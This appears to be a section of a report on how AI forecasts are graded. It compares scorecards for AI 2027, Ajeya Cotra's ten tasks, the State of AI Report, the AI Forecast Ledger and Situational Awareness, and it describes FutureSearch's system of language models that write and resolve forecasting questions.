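One grade depended on a drawing error in a published graph. The graph showed the forecast length of coding tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time, but the forecasters had drawn the curve incorrectly. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as the published curve but 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the model behind it. Readers in 2025 could have seen only the curve, so arguably 0.66 grades the published forecast, while 1.04 grades what the forecasters believed.

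The authors graded most of AI 2027's prose as on pace, though they admitted that some of it was easy to predict. A long passage on how companies train their models "was already true at the time we published". One clear miss was the size of the leading company's advantage. In the scenario, OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months, but the real leader was at most about two months ahead. Other sentences had no definite answer. One prediction was that companies would update their models "frequently", and a reader who had taken this to mean every day or week gave it only a B or B-minus.

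The lowest grade, 17%, went to the progress multiplier, also called uplift. Second Thoughts (2026), a blog about AI's effects, at first took this to mean that the multiplier was 17% of its predicted value. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that it had risen about as fast as expected, but from a lower starting point. His co-author Eli Lifland described the pace as "17% slower" than predicted, which would be a grade of 83%, so he presumably meant 17% as fast.

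An invented example illustrates Kokotajlo's explanation. Suppose the authors predicted that the multiplier would rise from 1.10 to 1.22, and now believe it rose from 1.00 to 1.12. The gain of 0.12 matches the prediction. But if a grader keeps the original starting point of 1.10, the gain is only 0.02, or 17% of the prediction. Nobody can observe the multiplier directly, so both the starting point and the result are guesses by the people being graded.

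### Fifty-three claims

A tracker whose maintainer has no connection to the authors split *AI 2027* into 53 claims and gave each a status. AI agents gather evidence every week, and the maintainer approves any change. By April 2026 the tracker listed 14 claims as confirmed, 3 as ahead, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as emerging and 9 as not yet testable. The maintainer's headline figure was the 27 claims (51%) that were confirmed, ahead or on track.

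The total depends most on how one counts the "Emerging" claims, and different choices give very different results from the same 53 statuses. These claims have some support but no verdict, because the maintainer requires explicit evidence before moving a claim beyond "Emerging".

| Way of adding up the statuses | Result |
|---|---|
| Only confirmed claims count | 14 of 53, or 26% |
| Confirmed, ahead and on track count | 27 of 53, or 51% |
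| The same, leaving out claims not yet testable | 27 of 44, or 61% |
| The same, with half credit for emerging claims | 33.5 of 44, or 76% |
| Leaving out emerging claims as well | 27 of 31, or 87% |

The strictest row is unfair to the scenario because many of the predicted events are not due until 2027. The most generous row is no better because it leaves out every claim that is hard to judge. Even the headline score includes ten claims that are only on track, and counting them amounts to forecasting that they will come true.

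The maintainer thought the tracker's 51% was broadly in line with the authors' 65%, but the tracker counts claims, while the authors measured speed. If everything in the scenario happened at 65% of the predicted pace, an event due after eight months would arrive after about twelve, and a strict grader could mark every claim as late.

The choice of claims affects a forecast's score as much as the categories do, and one grader could give the same few pages 100% while another gives them 0%. In July 2025, *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (wingspan, 2025) examined an earlier tracker that reported "100% accuracy" and found that the claims it had resolved were obvious, very general or already true at publication. The article instead graded the only two numerical predictions in AI 2027's first chapter, both about benchmark scores, and found that actual scores were behind the forecast on both.

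When the same graders scored the scenario again in August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put reality at roughly 70% to 90% of the predicted pace, up from 65%. But it left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025 because they were old. The benchmark predictions included one of the worst misses, so some of the improvement may come from leaving out old predictions.

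By then the largest error was about how prominent an issue AI is for the public. The survey the authors had chosen showed no increase, but AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier, and they wondered whether they should have picked a better measure. A commenter trusted the survey over their impression, because people who work on AI mostly hear from others who care about it. One of the authors agreed that a reader who knew nothing else should trust the survey, but suggested looking at other measures, such as how many members of Congress talk about catastrophic risks from AI.

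The author also relayed an argument for leaving salience out, since the pace of AI progress doesn't depend on whether the public notices. This is a good argument, but it would have been better to make it before the survey results came in. The authors use the grade to adjust their forecasts, so dropping their worst category would also have brought forward their predicted dates for advanced AI.

### The same claim under different graders

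*AI 2027* predicted that "mid-2025 agents" would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified. Its authors and the outside tracker both judged progress to be behind this prediction, citing a best score of 74.5%. Other graders used the same benchmark but reached different conclusions about how far behind progress was.

| Grader | Score at the start | Score reached | Share of the predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
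| AI Futures Project, February 2026 | 72% | 74.5% | 19% |
| wingspan, July 2025 | About 65% | 75% | 50% |
| *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), October, with a start from its comments | 70.3% | 82% | 80% |

The last column divides the actual gain by the gain needed to reach 85%. Most of the difference between the first two rows comes from the starting score. The third row uses scores from "parallel compute", in which a model makes several attempts at each problem and a scoring program picks one. The post called this result "remarkably close", only a month late and three points short. A commenter objected that nobody knew how many attempts the developer had allowed, and that those attempts might cost more than paying a person. Christiano had addressed a similar problem in advance for the Olympiad bet, but *AI 2027* had no rule about multiple attempts.

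The deadline was also unclear. Lifland told wingspan that "mid 2025" meant the end of August and apologised for not saying so earlier. He thought the middle of the period was also a natural reading.

The other numerical prediction was a score of 65% on OSWorld, a test of computer use, but a corrected version of the test came out after the scenario was released. *Checking in on AI-2027* counted scores of 62% in late September and 70% in early October, both on the corrected version. A commenter pointed out that one model had scored 28% on the original and 36% on the corrected version, and estimated that the best score on the original would be about 56%. The post's author replied that a different model had scored lower on the corrected version than on the original, and that skilled people scored about 70% on both. Either way, the prediction as written had become hard to check because developers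 had moved to the corrected version.

Graders can disagree even more about a forecast without numbers. The scenario says the training that teaches OpenBrain's Agent-1 to write code will, by late 2025, "also make it a good hacker". In February 2026 its authors judged that AI was very strong at helping human hackers but its ability to hack alone was unclear. Two months later Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws by itself.

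The outside tracker matched Mythos's hacking to Agent-2, a stronger model that the scenario places in early 2027, and judged that the prediction had come true about a year early. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) matched it to the sentence about Agent-1, which would make the prediction a few months late. The graders agreed on what Mythos had done, but they could score it differently because the scenario described hacking in more than one place and gave no test for either model. The disagreement affects the tracker maintainer's broader conclusion that AI's risks arrive earlier than its capabilities, because Mythos was the main example.

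FutureSearch also made some looser matches. It compared the scenario's account of a company sidelining or firing individual "AI safety sympathizers" in May 2027 with the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk in February 2026. Both involve treating concern for safety as disloyalty, but a government blacklisting a company is a different event from a company dismissing its staff. A grader who looks for similar themes will find more successes than one who asks whether the described event happened. FutureSearch acknowledged that it could not measure how many details were right, and it moved its own forecast for superhuman coders by only a year, from 2032 to 2031.

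### Cotra's ten tasks

Ajeya Cotra, whose test for full automation of AI research is described earlier in this report, also published ten smaller forecasts in January 2026. In each of five categories, she named one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. Her task descriptions on Planned Obsolescence are a sentence or two each. They are more precise than most of *AI 2027* but much shorter than the criteria on Metaculus.

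In August she scored them early, with help from two AI models, Fable and Sol. Planned Obsolescence gives her verdicts as of August 13.

| Category | Task at 80% | Verdict | Task at 20% | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game play | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
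| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done, but possible by December |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game, or a visual novel better than a named one | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue could publish | Ambiguous |

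After AI agents found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and formal proof checkers verified them, Cotra posted that the forecast about a mathematics paper had been beaten. Several people replied that AI could not explain its results well enough to write the paper by itself. The forecast said "write a paper", but Cotra had mostly been thinking about the mathematics. She called the outcome ambiguous but "beaten in spirit".

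For the birthday party, by contrast, every part of the job seemed within AI's reach, from sending invitations to ordering the cake, but Cotra knew of no documented case of an AI doing all of it. Fable thought it had probably happened without anyone publishing it, while Sol thought it probably had not. Cotra leaned towards Sol's view, but suggested that agents might be able to do it if someone spent more on setting them up than a child's party is worth. In her January post, she had promised to rely on friends who understand AI well when a task was too expensive to test. That rule suits a forecast about what AI could do, but Sol seems to have answered whether anyone had actually got an AI to organise a party.

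These two verdicts have a large effect on her score. Under the Brier score, her penalty for the paper is 0.64 if it counts as done and 0.04 if it does not, and the reverse is true for the party. Averaged over ten forecasts, the least and most favourable readings of the two tasks differ by 0.12. If her probabilities are exactly right, she should expect an average score of 0.16, so the choice of readings could shift her score by three-quarters of that amount.

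Cotra marked the Pokémon forecast as done, but that also required judgement. Claude Opus 4.7 took several months to finish *Pokémon Red*, while Fable finished a newer version in about 50 hours, which she thought was close to a ten-year-old's time. She preferred to compare how much computation the AI and the child used. She roughly estimated that a child's brain uses far more, so even a slow AI player might do better than the child by that measure.

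The models were useful assistants but needed supervision. Fable's first answer was that AI had already made the four-minute film. When Cotra asked both models for specific examples, they could find only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. Sol also ran on a faster, weaker setting for part of the conversation because of a payment problem, so it is hard to tell which setting produced which of its judgments.

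Overall, Cotra judged that the milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She said she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI. If so, a forecaster who sticks to checkable tasks will tend to see faster progress than AI is making on work that is harder to describe.

### Half credit and fixed tests

The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them in the following edition. According to State of AI Report (2026), 33 of 69 graded predictions were hits, 13 were partial and 23 were misses. The success rate is 48% if only hits count and 57% if partials get half credit. Brooks's scorecard for robots has no partial grade.

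Partial credit made little difference until recently. Of the ten predictions from 2025, two were hits, five were partial and three were misses, which gives 20% on the strict rule and 45% with half credit. A prediction earns a partial if it was "directionally right" but failed a specific condition. For example, State of AI Report had predicted that an AI-driven cyberattack would trigger the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the United Nations. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) grades this as partial because the Security Council discussed AI risks, although it found no attack that had triggered an emergency debate. A stricter grader would count the prediction as a miss.

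The scorecard gives a reason for every verdict, so readers can find inconsistencies. In 2021 the report predicted that a small image-recognition model would match the 90.88% score of the best existing one with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The new model scored 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters. The scorecard records a hit, although the model missed both conditions and the report's definition of a partial includes a threshold "approached but not crossed". It also records a partial for a prediction about an election investigation, with the comment "Not yet, but there's still time", but a miss for another prediction that had "not yet" come true.

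State of AI Report promises never to edit the original wording of its predictions. But according to its scorecard, it "broadened" a prediction that a large AI company would acquire a maker of specialised chips, so that it also covered a company building its own, and then recorded it as a hit. One of its newest predictions is just "AGI 2027." The scorecard shows no criteria for it, so whoever grades it next year will first have to decide what it meant.

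The AI Forecast Ledger collects forecasts by well-known people and adds a line to each explaining how it will be graded. Two AI models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, then check the verdict blind. By September 2026 the site had settled five of its 11 forecasts, one as a hit and four as misses. It gives no half credit, and it leaves open forecasts out of the total even if they are "on track".

A fixed test makes grading more consistent, but someone still writes the test after the forecast. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The ledger's test is whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, reducing demand for them or their numbers. It lists his forecast as wrong because the number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. Hinton's advice about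 training was probably bad, but he predicted that deep learning would read scans better than radiologists, and the number of radiologists doesn't measure that. Hospitals could hire more radiologists even if software outperformed them. The two AI models agreed on the verdict, but this shows only that the verdict fits the evidence under the ledger's test.

A forecast's grade can depend heavily on how the grader reads it. Sam Altman forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and the ledger lists this as missed. The AI Futures Project judged a very similar sentence from its own scenario, that in 2025 "AIs function more like employees", to be "fairly accurate", citing the rapid growth of a coding agent. Both grades could be right, because an agent can succeed with programmers without being much like an employee.

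The forecaster can also disagree with the graders. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would soon write 90% of code. Amodei had called the prediction "absolutely true", but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that it was probably false in a straightforward sense, and the ledger counts it as a miss. Part of the problem is that lines of merged code are easy to count but may not show how much work AI has saved.

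### Two scorecards for one essay

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay from June 2024, predicted AGI by 2027, trillion-dollar computing clusters and an AI arms race between the United States and China. Two scorecards from about two years later listed different predictions as its clearest miss.

For *How did Leo do?* (2026), Jamie Harris had Claude check the main claims of Aschenbrenner's essay in March 2026 and had Gemini criticise the results twice. The evaluation named AI revenue as the clearest miss. Aschenbrenner had predicted a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the best figure in March was $60 billion. A commenter replied that an error of less than a factor of two was not so bad, especially with months to go. Harris agreed that the rating seemed harsh and softened the wording.

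Another commenter built a scorecard that listed three predictions as on track, two as open and one, that open-source AI would fade, as wrong. According to the scorecard, freely available Chinese models were only about three to six months behind the best private ones. The commenter graded what a careful reader in 2024 would have taken the essay to mean. On a narrower reading, that the very best models would stay private, Aschenbrenner was still right. In the discussion, the commenter wondered whether "right mechanism, wrong conclusion" would be fairer than "wrong". The commenter had also written that the verdict would reverse if the gap grew beyond about 18 months for two generations of models in a row.

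Neither list was an obvious summary of the essay. One reader thought the essay's central claim was an arms race with China and saw no sign of such a race, while another thought Chinese companies' progress counted somewhat in Aschenbrenner's favour. Harris then added a section on China to the evaluation. An overall grade for the essay would depend heavily on whether the grader treats the China claim as one among many or as the basis for the others.

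### Language models as question writers and judges

All these graders had to work with forecasts that someone else had worded loosely. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at FutureSearch in which language models write precise questions in advance and resolve them later. The system was meant to produce enough good questions to measure how well AI can forecast.

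The system starts from "seeds", pieces of text that suggest a subject. In late September 2025 it used 2,500 of them, mostly news articles, plus revenue forecasts for 500 large American companies. AI agents with web access proposed one to seven rough questions for each seed, 14,073 in all. Other agents then added exact resolution criteria. Without web searches at this stage, the models would write questions about events that organisers had already postponed, or invent sources.

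Next, separate agents checked each question. One judged whether more research and better judgement would help a forecaster, and another judged whether the wording was ambiguous. To be kept, a question needed the top grade, "great", on both, and a third agent had to be very certain that an AI could find the answer later. The system also made a quick forecast to look for trivial questions, but the researchers kept the few it found. After these checks and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, about one in nine.

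All the questions had deadlines by the end of 2025. In January 2026, three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer. They disagreed on 131 questions, and for those an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 gave a further opinion. The system resolved 436 questions "yes" and 1,058 "no", and annulled five.

Bosse and colleagues then paid an expert forecaster to resolve 100 of the questions by hand. The system had made four mistakes. It gave the wrong answer twice, and twice it gave an answer where it should have annulled the question. To estimate the error rate for the whole set, they treated every possible rate as equally likely before looking at the sample, which amounts to adding one imaginary error and one imaginary success:

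(4 + 1) ÷ (100 + 2) ≈ 4.9%

With only 100 checks, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 9.8%, or about 24 to 147 mistakes across 1,499 questions. By the same method, about 3.9% of the questions needed annulment, compared with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus. The comparison somewhat favors the system because its questions ran for less than three months, while a Metaculus question can stay open for years, leaving much more time for its sources to disappear.

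Outside human forecasters were less impressed by the questions themselves. They reviewed 149 and accepted about 75%, judging 17% trivial or uninteresting and 8% too flawed to resolve properly. Better forecasters did score better on the questions, with Gemini 3 Pro's Brier score of 0.134 better than the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash's 0.179.

The resolver's Gemini agents tended to accept search results without checking whether the criteria allowed that source, and they would not have annulled any questions on their own. They also had trouble with databases that require users to fill in a form, and with confirming that obscure events had not happened. If nobody reports an American attack on Greenland, it is safe to conclude that there was none, but an agency may add five names to a sanctions list without anyone reporting it. Cotra's birthday party is a similar case, because a successful party organised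 by AI might never make the news.

Extra copies of a model don't correct a mistake they all share, so a panel of models needs some variety. The two Gemini agents with identical instructions disagreed with each other on 70 questions, while the agent with different instructions disagreed with each of them on 100 or more.

The low error rates are good evidence that language models can resolve questions that have published answers. The questions covered subjects such as court cases, hurricanes, drug approvals and diplomacy, but AI was not among the 12 main topics. More importantly, the checks removed any question an agent did not consider very clear, so the error rate applies only to the clearest ninth of the questions the system wrote. Almost all of these had an answer to find, so the human expert's answers could serve as the answer key.

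No expert has an answer key for "Has AGI arrived?", and a vote among models can't supply one. A model can help by collecting evidence for each clause of a definition that people have already agreed on. But given a news article about AGI as a seed, the FutureSearch system would probably reject the question as ambiguous or turn it into one with a clear source, such as whether OpenAI will announce AGI before the end of the year.
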